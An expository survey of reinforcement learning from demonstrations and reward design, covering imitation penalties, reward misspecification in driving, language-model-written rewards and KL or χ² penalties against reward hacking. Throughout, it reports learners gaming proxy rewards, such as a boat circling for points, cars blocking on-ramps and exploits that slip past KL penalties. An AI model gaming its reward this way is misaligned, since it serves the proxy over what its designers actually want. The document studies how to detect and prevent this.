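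One of their tests closely resembles the cup example. In a small grid world, two paths led to a goal, and the learner earned 1 for reaching it and 0 otherwise. The demonstrations showed only the longer path, which has a lower discounted return. After training on the demonstrations, both NAC and DQfD took the long path. After practice, NAC switched to the short path but DQfD did not. Gao and colleagues attribute this to DQfD's imitation loss. The simplified calculation above supports their explanation, because with a goal reward of 1, the difference between the two paths is too small to outweigh a margin loss with a weight of 1.

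They also corrupted demonstrations in the racing game by making a trained program take the action it rated worst 30%, 50% or 80% of the time. Because the program was driving, each mistake also affected what happened next. Behaviour cloning suffered most and DQfD somewhat less, while NAC did best. With about 150,000 steps from the three non-expert human players, DQfD was ahead at first but NAC soon overtook it.

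In another experiment, Gao and colleagues replaced the reward, which had included penalties for leaving the lane and for damage, with the square of the car's speed. NAC again did best when it learned from the recordings alone, and DQfD got much worse. They describe the new reward as less informative, because the learner has to discover that crashes reduce its later speed. If a driver cares about crashes for reasons other than lost speed, the new reward also defines a different task.

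NAC would take the cup past the vase. With returns of 14 and 10 and α = 1, its formula gives the short path a probability of 98%. The formula depends only on the returns and α, not on the clone's 5%.

Jing and colleagues still use the teacher but limit its role. They first prove that a fixed penalty for differing from an imperfect teacher can shift the best policy. At the policy with the highest return, a small change leaves the return almost unaffected. If that change also brings the policy noticeably closer to the teacher's, the penalty falls by more than the return does, so the learner settles on a policy between the two. Decaying the penalty reduces this shift but removes it only when the penalty's weight reaches zero.

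They replace the penalty with a constraint. The learner maximises the return as long as its occupancy measure stays within a distance d of the teacher's, and inside that limit the demonstrations have no influence. If the learner starts outside the limit, it first imitates the teacher until it is close enough. At each iteration the limit grows by a small fraction ε:

d ← d + εd

In the cup example, the distance can be the KL divergence between the learner's choice of path and the clone's, although Jing and colleagues use a different measure. The robot may then take the short path up to 17% of the time when d = 0.1, and up to half the time when d = 0.83. Once d reaches log 20, about 3.0, the robot may always take the short path, and the reward alone determines its choice. If ε is 0.002, d takes about 1,700 iterations to grow from 0.1 to log 20.

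Jing and colleagues tested the method on six simulated control tasks with sparse rewards, using one demonstration per task from a partly trained program. The table gives the results for Ant, a four-legged walker, measured by the task's original dense reward.

| Method | Ant score |
|---|---|
| The demonstration | 1,942 |
| PPO without demonstrations | −2,333 |
| Imitation without rewards | 968 |
| Pretraining, then reinforcement learning | −5,377 |
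| Kang and colleagues | −69 |
| Fixed penalty | −3,711 |
| Decaying penalty | −117 |
| Loosening constraint | 2,646 |

Only the loosening constraint beat the demonstration. On simpler tasks, such as driving a car up a hill, the gaps were smaller. In tests with a simulated running robot, a very large initial limit gave the learner no useful guidance, and a very small one that never grew limited how well the final policy performed.

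These experiments support the claim that a learner can outperform a weak teacher. The partly trained programs had learned from the task's reward, and Gao and colleagues' corrupted driver took actions to which it assigned the lowest value. The teachers' departures from the reward were therefore mistakes, so the results don't show what happens when a competent teacher acts on a reason that the reward omits.

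In *Reinforcement learning with Demonstrations from Mismatched Task under Sparse Reward*, Guo, Gao and colleagues (2022) study teachers who did a different task well. A simulated robot arm had to insert a peg into a hole and received a reward of 1 only when it succeeded. All 40 demonstrations used a hole shaped like the digit 0, while the new tasks had holes shaped like the digits 1 to 4. In a harder version, the hole also moved by an unknown amount.

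Placing such demonstrations in the replay buffer can hurt learning, because the learner follows the old movement, fails repeatedly and lowers its value estimate for the teacher's whole path, although most of it was useful. Guo and colleagues instead estimate the value of each demonstrated state in the original task and use it as a potential for reward shaping. They train the estimate towards 0 for states sampled from elsewhere, and use a higher discount factor in the new task.

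The higher discount factor gives the learner a small reward for following the teacher. Suppose the original discount factor is γ₀ and the new one is γ. Before the demonstration reaches its goal, the value of each state is γ₀ times the value of the next, so the shaping reward for a step along the path is

γV(s′) − V(s) = γV(s′) − γ₀V(s′) = (γ − γ₀)V(s′)

If γ₀ is 0.9, γ is 0.99 and V(s′) is 0.5, the reward is 0.045. If the discount factors were equal, it would be 0. Because the extra rewards come from a potential, they don't change the best policy for the new task.

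The method did best on all four new shapes. When the hole kept its original shape and moved within a 4 by 4 millimetre square, the method did about as well as replaying the demonstrations. Its lead grew as the square widened to 8 millimetres and the shape changed. Guo and colleagues expect the benefit to fade when the tasks have too little in common.

In the cup example, this method would treat the long path as a good solution to an earlier task. The robot would lose potential when it first stepped towards the vase and regain it when it reached the goal. It would probably explore the long path first, but taking the short one would still be the best policy.

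### A method that allows the reward to be wrong

*Imitation Learning with Demonstrations and Shaping Rewards* (Judah, Fern and colleagues, 2014) instead gives the teacher priority over the reward. The learner should reproduce the teacher's behaviour, and the reward contains only rules of thumb, such as penalties for collisions. The aim is for the learner to need fewer demonstrations when the reward is good, and to follow the teacher when it is not.

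Their method, SHAIL (shaped imitation learning), first finds the policy that best predicts the demonstrated actions, without using the reward. It then looks for the policy with the highest expected reward among those that predict the actions almost as well:

maximise V(π) subject to L(π) ≥ L* − 0.01 · |D|

Here V(π) is the expected total reward, L(π) is the sum of the log-probabilities that the policy gives to the teacher's actions, L* is the highest possible sum, and |D| is the number of demonstrated steps. The policy may therefore give the teacher's actions a probability about 1% lower on average than the best imitator does. The reward has much more influence in states that the demonstrations don't cover.

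In practice the algorithm maximises V(π) + λL(π). It raises λ until the solution satisfies the constraint, then searches for a smaller λ that still does. This resembles an ordinary imitation loss, except that the required accuracy determines the weight. If every reward doubled, the algorithm could double λ to keep the teacher's influence the same.

Judah and colleagues also prove that a bad reward cannot worsen the worst-case guarantee. Suppose the teacher's policy is one of a finite set of candidates, and the learner picks the candidate with the highest reward that matches all N demonstrations. With probability at least 1 − δ, its chance of differing from the teacher at some point in a new episode is at most

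(1/N) · log(M/δ)

M is the number of candidates whose reward is at least as high as that of the teacher's policy. With a million candidates, 100 demonstrations and δ = 0.05, the bound is about 17% without a reward. It falls to about 10% if the reward places only a thousand candidates at or above the teacher's policy. Even if the reward ranks the teacher's policy last, M is a million and the bound stays at about 17%. The proof assumes that the learner can match every demonstration exactly, which real learners often cannot do.

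The main experiment used a simulated motorway with three traffic lanes and two hard shoulders. The teacher was a program that tailgated small cars but kept its distance from large ones. At first the reward penalised only collisions and driving on the shoulder, which was consistent with how the teacher drove. Judah and colleagues then added a penalty for all tailgating, so that the reward contradicted part of the behaviour they wanted the learner to copy.

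This conflict made SHAIL perform worse than with the consistent reward. It still matched the demonstrations about as well as imitation without a reward did, and it predicted the teacher better in new situations. It also scored higher on the teacher's reward function, which the learner never saw. The learner could evidently use the correct penalties for collisions and shoulder driving despite the wrong one for tailgating. Judah and colleagues repeated the experiment 50 times, but all the teachers were programs, and each followed a known reward consistently.

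In the cup example, suppose 5 of the 100 recordings take the short path, and count each path as one demonstrated action. SHAIL's allowance lets the robot raise the short path's share from 5% to about 9%. Multiplying the rewards by a thousand would not change this limit. So the robot takes the long path on most trips, whether the teacher was protecting the vase or had overlooked a shortcut.

NAC and SHAIL would make opposite mistakes in this room. If the written reward is complete, the SHAIL robot wastes four steps on about nine trips in ten. If the reward omits the vase, the NAC robot knocks the vase over on about one trip in ten, given the risk assumed earlier for the short path.

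## Why rewards for complex tasks are hard to write

The engineer who wrote the reward for carrying the cup may never have thought about the vase. Writing a reward is hard in two separate ways. The engineer has to define success, which means deciding how much each outcome is worth, and give the learner enough guidance to achieve it. Demonstrations help a great deal with guidance, but they do not add anything the engineer left out of the written definition of success.

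### Defining success and guiding the learner

Defining success can be much easier than writing a reward that guides a robot towards it. In one task from ManiSkill, a collection of simulated tabletop tasks, a robot arm has to plug in a charger. A single line of code defines success as the charger being within 5 millimetres and 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees) of its final position. In *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) had an AI model write a reward to guide the arm there. The model's first attempt had eight weighted terms, including ones for the gripper's height above the charger, grasping the charger, and the charger's angle to the socket.

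Across 12 ManiSkill tasks, learners given only a sparse reward for success had an average success rate of 17%, compared with 74% for learners given the benchmark's hand-written dense rewards. Demonstrations can replace much of the guidance that dense rewards provide. Vecerik and colleagues found that, with demonstrations, their robot learned insertion tasks nearly as well from a sparse reward as from a shaped one. Demonstrations can therefore remove most of the difficulty of writing a reward when success is easy to define and check, as with a plug in a socket.

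Demonstrations help less when the success check misses part of what people want. In HumanoidBench, a set of simulated tasks for a humanoid robot, one task is to deliver a package. Lee and colleagues instruct the robot to stand behind the package, keep contact and push it gently to the goal. The success check covers only the result, so a robot that kicks or throws the package also passes. If an engineer added recordings of gentle pushing, the learner would find the reward earlier in training. But throwing would still earn the same reward faster than pushing, so only a strong enough imitation term would keep the robot pushing.

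There is not even an agreed way to check whether a car has driven well. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) says a driving reward should measure many things, including progress, time, collisions, traffic law, fuel, wear, passenger comfort and effects on other people. Passengers, manufacturers and regulators would weight these differently. Progress alone is hard to define. If the reward is the fraction of the route covered, a car that always stops halfway has the same expected return as one that completes half its trips and never starts the others, though Knox and colleagues would much rather use the second.

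On physical robots, even a clear definition may be hard to apply. Ibarz, Tan and colleagues point out in *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) that a real robot has to work out from its sensors whether the task is done, while a simulator has direct access to that information.

### How errors get into a reward

An agent can learn to collect intermediate rewards without completing the task. In 2016, OpenAI trained a program on *CoastRunners*, a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the course. The program learned to circle in a lagoon and hit the same three targets whenever they reappeared. It scored about 20% more than human players without finishing the race. Popov and colleagues had a similar problem in 2017 with a robot arm that stacked Lego bricks. One of their intermediate rewards depended on the height of a brick's underside, and the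 arm learned to turn the brick upside down instead of lifting it onto the other brick.

Such errors are easy to make because a reward can look right at every step and still favor the wrong behavior overall. Suppose an engineer gives the kitchen robot 0 for each step with the mug on the counter, 0.1 for each step with the mug in its gripper, and 1 for putting it in the rack, which ends the episode. This ranking is sensible, but with γ = 0.99, holding the mug forever has a return of 0.1 / (1 − 0.99) = 10, so the best policy never puts it down.

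Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) found in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* that experts often think about rewards in this step-by-step way. They asked 30 practitioners to design a reward for a small grid world with food in one corner and water in another. The agent should spend as many of its 200 steps as possible not hungry. It can eat only when it is not thirsty, and at each step it has a one-in-ten chance of becoming thirsty. The reward was just four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst, and the practitioners also chose a learning algorithm and its settings.

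Even so, 53% of them wrote a reward whose best policy differed significantly from what they intended. For example, if being hungry but not thirsty earns at least as much as being fed, the best policy is to stay at the water and drink.

Engineers can also tune a reward too closely to one algorithm. Of 24 experts whom Booth and colleagues surveyed, 92% had designed their latest reward by trial and error, writing a reward, training a learner and adjusting the numbers after seeing the result. To study the consequences, the researchers compared thousands of rewards for the grid world under different discount factors, learning rates and algorithms. They ranked the rewards by how long the trained agents stayed fed. The rankings under different settings were largely uncorrelated, so a reward's performance with one learner did little to predict its performance with another. Of the 30 practitioners,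 68% had overfitted their reward in this way.

If an engineer tunes a reward with an ordinary learner and then adds demonstrations, the learning algorithm changes and the reward may no longer suit it. Booth and colleagues' result suggests this risk, though they did not test demonstrations.

Other errors come from leaving something out of the reward. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), which compares methods for writing rewards automatically, describes a simulated care robot that had to scratch a patient's itch. The robot scored well on the benchmark's reward for the task, even though at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with over 3 kilonewtons of force, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms and enough to cause severe pain. The behaviour received a low score on a separate measure of human preferences.

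*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) explains that many omissions occur because designers picture only certain situations when they write a reward. The reward leads to good behaviour in those situations, but the robot then meets one the designers did not picture, such as a new type of terrain. The paper proposes that the robot should treat the written reward as evidence about what the designer wants, and avoid risks where that evidence is weak.

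### An audit of driving rewards

A reward can include everything that matters and still weight it wrongly. Suppose a car earns up to 100 points for a trip, in proportion to the distance covered, and loses 30 for a crash. Crashing halfway earns 50 − 30 = 20 points and staying parked earns 0, so the crash scores higher, even though almost anyone would prefer that the car stayed parked.

Knox and colleagues checked published rewards for this error. They reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars and studied 10 closely, often writing to the researchers for missing details. They could compare crashing halfway with staying parked under nine of the 10 rewards, and seven of those gave crashing the higher return.

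The other two rewards got the order right but still accepted too many crashes. To measure this, Knox and colleagues calculated the point at which driving and staying parked have the same expected return:

G(parked) = p · G(success) + (1 − p) · G(crash)

Suppose a car's return is 100 for completing a trip, −100 for crashing and 0 for staying parked. Driving and parking then have the same expected return when the probability of completing the trip is 0.5. Under this reward, the car should set off even if it crashes on nearly half its trips.

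Knox and colleagues converted the break-even points into kilometres per crash and compared them with US accident figures. Even the strictest of the nine rewards allowed a car to crash about 2,000 times as often as a drunk 16- or 17-year-old. That gap is far too large to be explained by the figure for drunk teenagers being a rough estimate, or by one of the rewards coming from a racing game, which doesn't need real-world safety standards.

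For trips of 10 kilometres and a limit of one crash per 100,000 kilometres, the penalty for a crash would have to be about 10,000 times the reward for a completed trip. Engineers have a practical reason to avoid such a large penalty: a learner that cannot drive yet crashes constantly, so the penalty teaches it to stay parked, and it never learns to drive.

Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a good policy, or making the crash penalty small at first and raising it to its true value during training. The starting policy could be cloned from a competent driver's demonstrations. Demonstrations may therefore indirectly help the engineer define success, because the penalty no longer has to be set too low to make learning possible.

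The audit also found that at least 13 of the 19 rewards mixed guidance into the definition of success, encouraging a way of driving instead of measuring results. One penalised lane changes, for example, which discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. Knox and colleagues closely studied eight of these 13 papers, and none of the eight separated the guidance from the true reward or discussed whether it changed the best policy.

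All eight research teams that described their design process used trial and error. This may be why Knox and colleagues found no spectacular loopholes like the circling boat. Engineers would have noticed a car driving in circles and changed the reward.

### Using a recording to test a reward

To compare the crash with the parked car, as Knox and colleagues do, an engineer needs only two trajectories and a person's judgement of which is better. A recorded demonstration can naturally serve as the better one. Before any training, the engineer can compare its return with that of a failed attempt. If the failure has the higher return, either the reward is wrong or the demonstration is worse than the engineer thought.

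Some automated methods already do something similar. CARD, for example, keeps trajectories from earlier rounds of training and checks whether a new reward ranks the successful ones above the failures. This saves computing time by rejecting some bad rewards before training. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) introduces a metric for how well a reward's ranking agrees with a person's, and warns that the metric can mislead if people's stated preferences differ from their actual ones.

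Passing such a test shows only that the reward ranks the tested recordings correctly. In the cup example, the teacher's careful trip has a return of 10. A trip in which the robot wanders for 20 steps before reaching the goal has a return of 0, so the reward passes a test that compares these two. A trip past the vase has a return of 14 even if the vase breaks. Comparing that trip with the teacher's would expose the error, but an engineer would include it only if they had already thought of the vase.

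Situations that look easy can be more useful tests of a reward than ones that look difficult. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) describes a method of searching for environments in which a driving reward might go wrong. One of the most revealing was a nearly empty road with two other cars. It scored as easy on a simple measure of difficulty, but the reward led the self-driving car to crash there. In simulated tests, the search helped designers find a good reward faster than choosing environments at random or by difficulty.

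When a learner behaves undesirably, Knox and colleagues suggest editing its trajectory to remove only that behaviour, then comparing the returns of the original and edited trajectories. If the original has the higher return, the reward probably has a loophole. This check helps only after someone has noticed the behaviour. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which covers autonomous driving, found no comprehensive way to validate rewards apart from Knox and colleagues' manual checks. It describes some of those checks as impractical in such a complex domain.

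### When a proxy is safe to optimise

A written reward is a proxy for the true reward, which would measure everything the designer cares about. Under the formal definition in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse et al., 2022), a learner can game a proxy if some change of policy raises the expected return under the proxy but lowers it under the true reward.

They prove that almost every proxy allows this. If the learner can choose any policy, including those that act partly at random, there are only two exceptions. Either the proxy and the true reward rank all policies in exactly the same order, or one of them gives every policy the same return and so provides no guidance.

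Ranking the outcomes correctly is not enough. Suppose a robot can drop a cup of tea, deliver it half full or deliver it full:

| Outcome | True reward | Proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped | 0 | 0 |
| Half full | 5 | 9 |
| Full | 10 | 10 |

Both rewards rank the outcomes in the same order. A robot that delivers a full cup 60% of the time and drops it otherwise has an expected return of 6 under both. If it switches to always delivering the cup half full, its return rises to 9 under the proxy but falls to 5 under the true reward.

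If the robot could choose only among the three fixed outcomes, this proxy would be safe. Skalse and colleagues show that safe but imperfect proxies exist for finite sets of policies. But a neural network's action probabilities vary continuously, so its policies don't form a finite set. Keeping the learner within a fixed distance of the teacher can limit how much true reward the learner loses, but it doesn't remove the problem, because the range of policies is still continuous. The theorem also doesn't establish whether training will lead to a harmful change, and a learner may improve under both rewards for a long time.

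Some behaviour has no correct reward in the usual Markov form, which depends only on the present state and action. Abel and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, considered tasks that a designer specifies as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of trajectories. They proved that each type includes tasks no Markov reward can express, and gave efficient algorithms that find a suitable reward when one exists.

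For example, suppose a robot has to rack two mugs with their handles pointing the same way, either both left or both right. When it places the second mug, its state does not include the direction of the first. Let a and b be the rewards for placing the first mug with its handle to the left or right, and c and d the discounted rewards for the second. The matching pairs return a + c and b + d, and the mismatched pairs return a + d and b + c. The two matching returns add up to a + b + c + d, and so do the two mismatched returns. If both matching pairs have the highest possible return, the mismatched pairs have the same average, so each of them must have the highest return too.

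Recordings do not solve this problem. If the teacher points both handles left half the time and both right the other half, a clone that cannot remember the first mug will choose each handle's direction at random and mismatch the handles half the time. The engineer still has to add the first handle's direction to the state.

### Rewards written by language models

Since 2023, researchers have increasingly used language models to write rewards. Eureka (Ma et al., 2023) prompts a model to write several candidate rewards as code and trains a policy on each. It keeps the best candidate and gives the model training statistics to use in revising the code. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* reports one round on a simulated button-pressing task in which the best of eight rewards led to a success rate of 89% and the worst to 0%.

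Lee and colleagues' Reward Design Agent also shows the model images of what the trained robot does. The model, GPT-5, splits the instructions into subtasks, scores each one, describes what went wrong and changes the code. In the package task, one version of the robot leaned its body against the box because the reward for moving forward outweighed the reward for touching the box with its hands. GPT-5 rewrote the code to multiply the reward for moving forward by a measure of contact with both hands, so the robot earned nothing for moving forward without that contact.

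The table gives average scores from 0 to 1. Success is the benchmark's own check, and alignment measures how well the robot followed the instructions.

| Reward | ManiSkill success | ManiSkill alignment | HumanoidBench success | HumanoidBench alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written, dense | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.08 | 0.25 |
| Eureka | 0.87 | 0.87 | Slightly above 0.42 | 0.47 |
| Reward Design Agent | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.42 | 0.70 |

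Language models clearly provided better guidance than the hand-written rewards in these tests, without any demonstrations. The evidence that they captured what people wanted is weaker. Another OpenAI model, GPT-4.1, produced the alignment scores by rating five videos of each policy, four times each. GPT-5 had also selected rewards by judging images, so the two models may miss the same problems. Lee and colleagues did not check the scores against human ratings.

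*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* did use human ratings, though only from two of its own authors, who judged how fully robots had completed their tasks. On Meta-World, a set of simple manipulation tasks, their ratings had a correlation of 0.78 with the benchmark's scores. The correlation was only 0.36 on the care tasks and 0.26 on HumanoidBench, where success can depend on things that are hard to see in a video, such as contact force. A model that judges from images is likely to have the same trouble. In some clips, the camera angle hid the outcome, but the model gave a score anyway.

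The raters also judged whether the robots moved as expected. On HumanoidBench, 70 of 73 ratings were the lowest possible. Nine of 67 trained policies earned more than 75% of the benchmark's reward for walking or crawling, and the raters found all nine unnatural. To check whether the reward was at fault, the researchers wrote two simple programs, one that hopped backwards and one that rocked in place. Both scored about as well as the trained policies. The score that guides the search for rewards is wrong, so a better search would not fix this.

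### Teaching people to give rewards

People can also reward a robot directly by rating its actions. In *Training People to Reward Robots*, Sun, Zhu and Howard (2025) tested whether novices can learn to do this well. They call their setting "reinforcement learning from demonstration", but their "demonstrations" are rewards that people give with a slider, not recordings of a task.

Twenty people taught a robot arm to move to a point. Each person used a slider to give a reward to each of eight combinations of a position and a movement, and the robot learned action values from these rewards. Half of the people then practised with a second slider that showed the ideal reward, calculated with a formula that subtracts points for distance from the target and for large movements.

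The formula is less intuitive than it sounds, because a move towards the target earns the same immediate reward as an equally large move away from it. The two moves differ only in their action values, which the learning algorithm calculates itself. Like Booth and colleagues' experts, the novices had to stop rating how good an action was overall.

After training, the error in the guided group's rewards fell by 83%, and the error in the robot's movements fell by 89%. The unguided group did not improve significantly. Sun and colleagues then tested a skill the participants had not trained on, moving to a line. The guided group's reward error fell by 64%. The robot's movement error fell by 70%, but this was not statistically significant (p = 0.27), so the evidence that training improved the robot's performance on the new skill is weak. Sun and colleagues think the measure may have been insensitive,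 since several policies earn the same total reward on that task.

The participants learned to reproduce a reward that the researchers had already written, but nobody has a known correct reward for how gently a robot should set down a mug.

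## When optimisation takes the learner away from the teacher

During training, a learner that improves on its teacher looks like one that games its reward, because both move away from the recorded behaviour while their reward rises. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, for example, Salimans and Chen's program raised its score both by collecting extra diamonds and by exploiting an apparent flaw in the emulator.

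To tell improvement from gaming, an engineer needs a measure that was not used in training. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) uses such a measure in a traffic simulation where a few self-driving cars influence the flow among human drivers. The true reward was higher when total commuting time was shorter, and the written reward was average speed. In ordinary traffic the two rise together. But cars trained on average speed learned to block the on-ramps, so traffic on the motorway sped up while the cars on the ramps stood still. The true reward fell to about −57,000, compared with about −2,300 under a standard model of human driving.

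Laidlaw and colleagues count a policy as gaming the reward if it does worse under the true reward than a reference policy, such as a model of ordinary human behaviour. They could apply this test because they had written both rewards for the simulation. Outside a simulation, nobody has the full true reward, but demonstrations can suggest what to measure. Human drivers hardly ever stop indefinitely on an on-ramp, and the teacher with the cup usually keeps away from the vase, although neither behaviour is part of the written reward. If a learner stops following such a pattern while its reward rises, an engineer has a specific change to investigate. Some patterns are only habits, so a person still has to judge whether the loss matters.

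### Driving with a reward for safety alone

Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, used demonstrations to supply most of what their driving reward left out. The demonstrations came from over 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco, cut into ten-second segments, 6.4 million of them for training. The reward covered only safety. A car that came within one metre of the nearest vehicle lost one point per metre of shortfall. It also lost up to two points for coming within a metre of the road's edge or leaving the road.

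Training maximised the policy's expected return plus λ times the average log-probability it assigned to the recorded drivers' actions. Both terms influence how the car drives in familiar situations, but the reward mostly determines how it drives in situations that the recordings hardly cover.

The table compares four methods that Lu and colleagues trained on the hardest tenth of scenes, which a classifier selected by predicting where an existing planning program would crash or nearly crash. A failure is a collision or a departure from the road. MGAIL is an imitation method that practises in the simulator and matches the states the teacher visits, without a written reward.

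| Method | Failures, hardest 1% of scenes | Failures, all scenes | Distance covered, relative to the recorded driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 5.8% | 3.6% | 98% |
| MGAIL | 4.2% | 2.5% | 97% |
| Reward alone | 4.3% | 5.6% | 71% |
| Imitation and reward | 2.6% | 2.8% | 88% |

On the hardest scenes, combining imitation with the reward led to 38% fewer failures than MGAIL and 40% fewer than training on the reward alone. Across all scenes, MGAIL did slightly better than the combination, though the gap was about as large as the variation between training runs. The reward therefore helped most where good demonstrations were scarce.

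The car trained on the reward alone swerved, accelerated abruptly and covered much less distance. The reward has no terms for comfort or progress, so nothing discouraged this. Collisions do lower the reward, so the car's many collisions were a failure to learn the task rather than a way of gaming the reward.

The combined method also covered less distance than the recorded drivers. This could be sensible caution or needless hesitation, and the safety reward cannot distinguish them. Lu and colleagues found that adding a small reward for progress made the car drive much farther without a major loss of safety, so at least some of the hesitation was probably needless. A large reward for progress made the driving worse.

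They also classified 40 failures each from the two best methods, the combined method and MGAIL. In 15 of the combined method's failures, another vehicle hit the car after it left the recorded route, compared with 6 of MGAIL's. The other vehicles replayed their recorded movements and could not brake, so the simulator sometimes penalised departures that real drivers might have accommodated. In another 7 of the combined method's failures, the car had moved into the wrong lane or merged badly, which never happened in MGAIL's sample. The reward contained no traffic rules, and the imitation term apparently did not fully compensate.

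### Diplomacy with human partners

In the board game Diplomacy, the reward is well defined, but unfamiliar play can still do harm. Seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe, and they need allies to make much progress. In the "no-press" version the players cannot talk, so they signal their intentions through moves, for example by supporting a neighbour's unit. If a game ends in a draw, each player's score is the square of their number of centres, divided by the sum of all the players' squared counts.

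Self-play worked in Go because a player has an opponent but no partners. Diplomacy allows many conventions for cooperating, and copies of one program can settle on ones that people don't use. DORA, an earlier program that learned by self-play without human data, was superhuman in a two-player version of Diplomacy but did badly in the full game with anyone except copies of itself.

Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, kept self-play close to human play with a KL penalty. Their program, Diplodocus, plans each turn by maximising

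u(π) − λ · KL(π ‖ τ)

where u is the expected score and τ is a clone of human players. The solution is the same as for a robot with a penalty for departing from a clone, with λ in place of β.

While planning, the program draws each player's λ from values between 0.0001 and 0.1, so it models some players as staying close to human habits and others as pursuing points more single-mindedly. After the first turn, it selects its own moves with λ = 0.0001. At that setting, raising a move's expected score by a tenth of a percentage point multiplies its odds by about 22,000. The human data therefore restrict the program's own moves very little, but they strongly shape its predictions of the other players' moves.

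Bakhtin and colleagues tested four programs in a tournament of 200 games with 62 people. Each game had one program and six people, who did not know which player was the program. Two versions of Diplodocus averaged 27% and 26% of the points (an equal share would be 14%). A program trained to exploit cloned human players averaged 23%. DORA averaged 13% and ranked 32nd of the 43 participants with at least five games. The standard errors were three to four percentage points, so Diplodocus clearly did better than DORA, but its lead over the program that averaged 23% could be due to chance.

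Three expert players also reviewed games without knowing which program had played them. All three rated DORA as poor, complaining that it picked needless fights and cooperated badly. Each named a version of Diplodocus as the strongest, but two chose the same version and the third called it "very weak".

Starting from human play helped little without a penalty for departing from it. In games among programs, a human clone further trained by self-play without the penalty averaged 15%, barely more than DORA's 13%, while the two versions of Diplodocus averaged 28% and 29%. Programs trained without the penalty also became worse at predicting human moves as training went on. Self-play results could not show this, because the partners in those games had changed in the same way.

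### Penalising departure from a reference policy

A KL penalty can also protect against errors in the reward. The larger its weight β, the more reward an action that the clone rarely takes must bring before the learner adopts it.

The penalty depends on how unusual an action is, regardless of why it earns more. Suppose a clone behaves in its usual way 90% of the time, makes a real improvement worth 4 extra points 5% of the time, and uses an exploit worth 10 extra points the other 5%. The improvement becomes more likely than the usual behaviour only when β is below about 1.4. The exploit does so below about 3.5, so any β low enough to favour the improvement over the usual behaviour also favours the exploit. At 1.4, the exploit is about 70 times as likely as the improvement.

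A strong KL penalty can also rule out good behaviour. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) describes a language model trained on a deliberately cautious reward without a KL penalty. The model moved far from its reference policy and still performed well in comparisons with human-written responses, so a large distance from the reference policy does not prove that a model is gaming its reward.

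A small distance also doesn't prove that the learner is behaving well. Suppose the clone uses an exploit worth R points once in R² episodes, and the learner uses it just often enough to gain about 10 points per episode on average. The table treats the exploit as a single choice in each episode. It also includes another measure of distance, the χ² (chi-squared) divergence. This is calculated by dividing the square of the learner's probability for each choice by the clone's probability, adding up the results and subtracting 1.

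| Reward for the exploit | Clone uses it | Learner uses it | KL divergence | χ² divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 episodes | 1 in 10 | 0.60 | 100 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 1,000 | 0.01 | 100 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in a trillion | 1 in 100,000 | 0.00015 | 100 |

In the last row, the learner behaves like the clone in nearly every episode and the KL divergence is almost zero, but the average reward is still 10 points higher. A learner that maximised the penalised reward would use the 10,000-point exploit more often, because with β = 1, using it in every episode incurs a penalty of only 18.4, the natural logarithm of 100 million.

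The exploit requires so little KL divergence because the probability of very large rewards falls more slowly than exponentially, which statisticians call a heavy tail. If the clone's chance of finding an exploit fell exponentially with R, the same gain of 10 points would require a KL divergence of about 10, however large R was. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove more generally in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that when errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, some policies earn arbitrarily high reward under a KL penalty while being no more useful than the reference policy. When the errors are light-tailed, weakening the penalty can make the best policy more useful without limit. The reward models they measured looked light-tailed, but they warn that future rewards may not be.

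### Penalising unfamiliar states

A penalty on actions can also miss small changes that add up. If a robot's hand drifts a millimetre further left than the clone's at each step, it is 20 centimetres off after 200 steps. Laidlaw and colleagues found the same problem in a simulation of diabetes treatment, where the written reward gave too much weight to the cost of insulin. A policy that gave slightly less insulin each time stayed close to the reference policy's actions, but the patient's glucose moved far outside the healthy range. They also prove that no penalty of this general kind, based on action probabilities, can guarantee an improvement in the true reward.

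They therefore compare occupancy measures, as Kang and colleagues did, but use the χ² divergence:

χ² = Σ ρ_learner(s, a)² / ρ_reference(s, a) − 1

As in that earlier method, they train a discriminator alongside the policy. Here it estimates how much more often the learner visits each state and takes each action than the reference policy does, and the program subtracts a multiple of this ratio from the reward.

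The method comes with a guarantee if the written and true rewards have a positive correlation r across the reference policy's behaviour. With both gains measured in standard deviations under the reference policy,

gain in true reward ≥ (1/r) · [gain in written reward − √((1 − r²) · χ²)]

The proof splits the written reward into r times the true reward and a remainder with variance 1 − r². The learner can raise the average of the remainder by visiting different states, but by no more than √(1 − r²) times √χ². Any further gain in the written reward must come from the true reward.

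Suppose r is 0.8, and the learner has gained 0.4 standard deviations of written reward with a χ² of 0.25. The subtracted term is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, so the true reward has risen by at least 0.1/0.8 = 0.125 standard deviations. If the learner continues until its gain is 0.6 and χ² is 1, the subtracted term is also 0.6 and the guaranteed improvement is zero, although the true reward may still have risen.

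The table gives true rewards from three of their simulations, where numbers closer to zero are better. In the pandemic simulation, the policy sets lockdown rules, and the written reward omits their political cost.

| Policy | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
| Written reward, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
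| KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 |
| χ² penalty on states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 |
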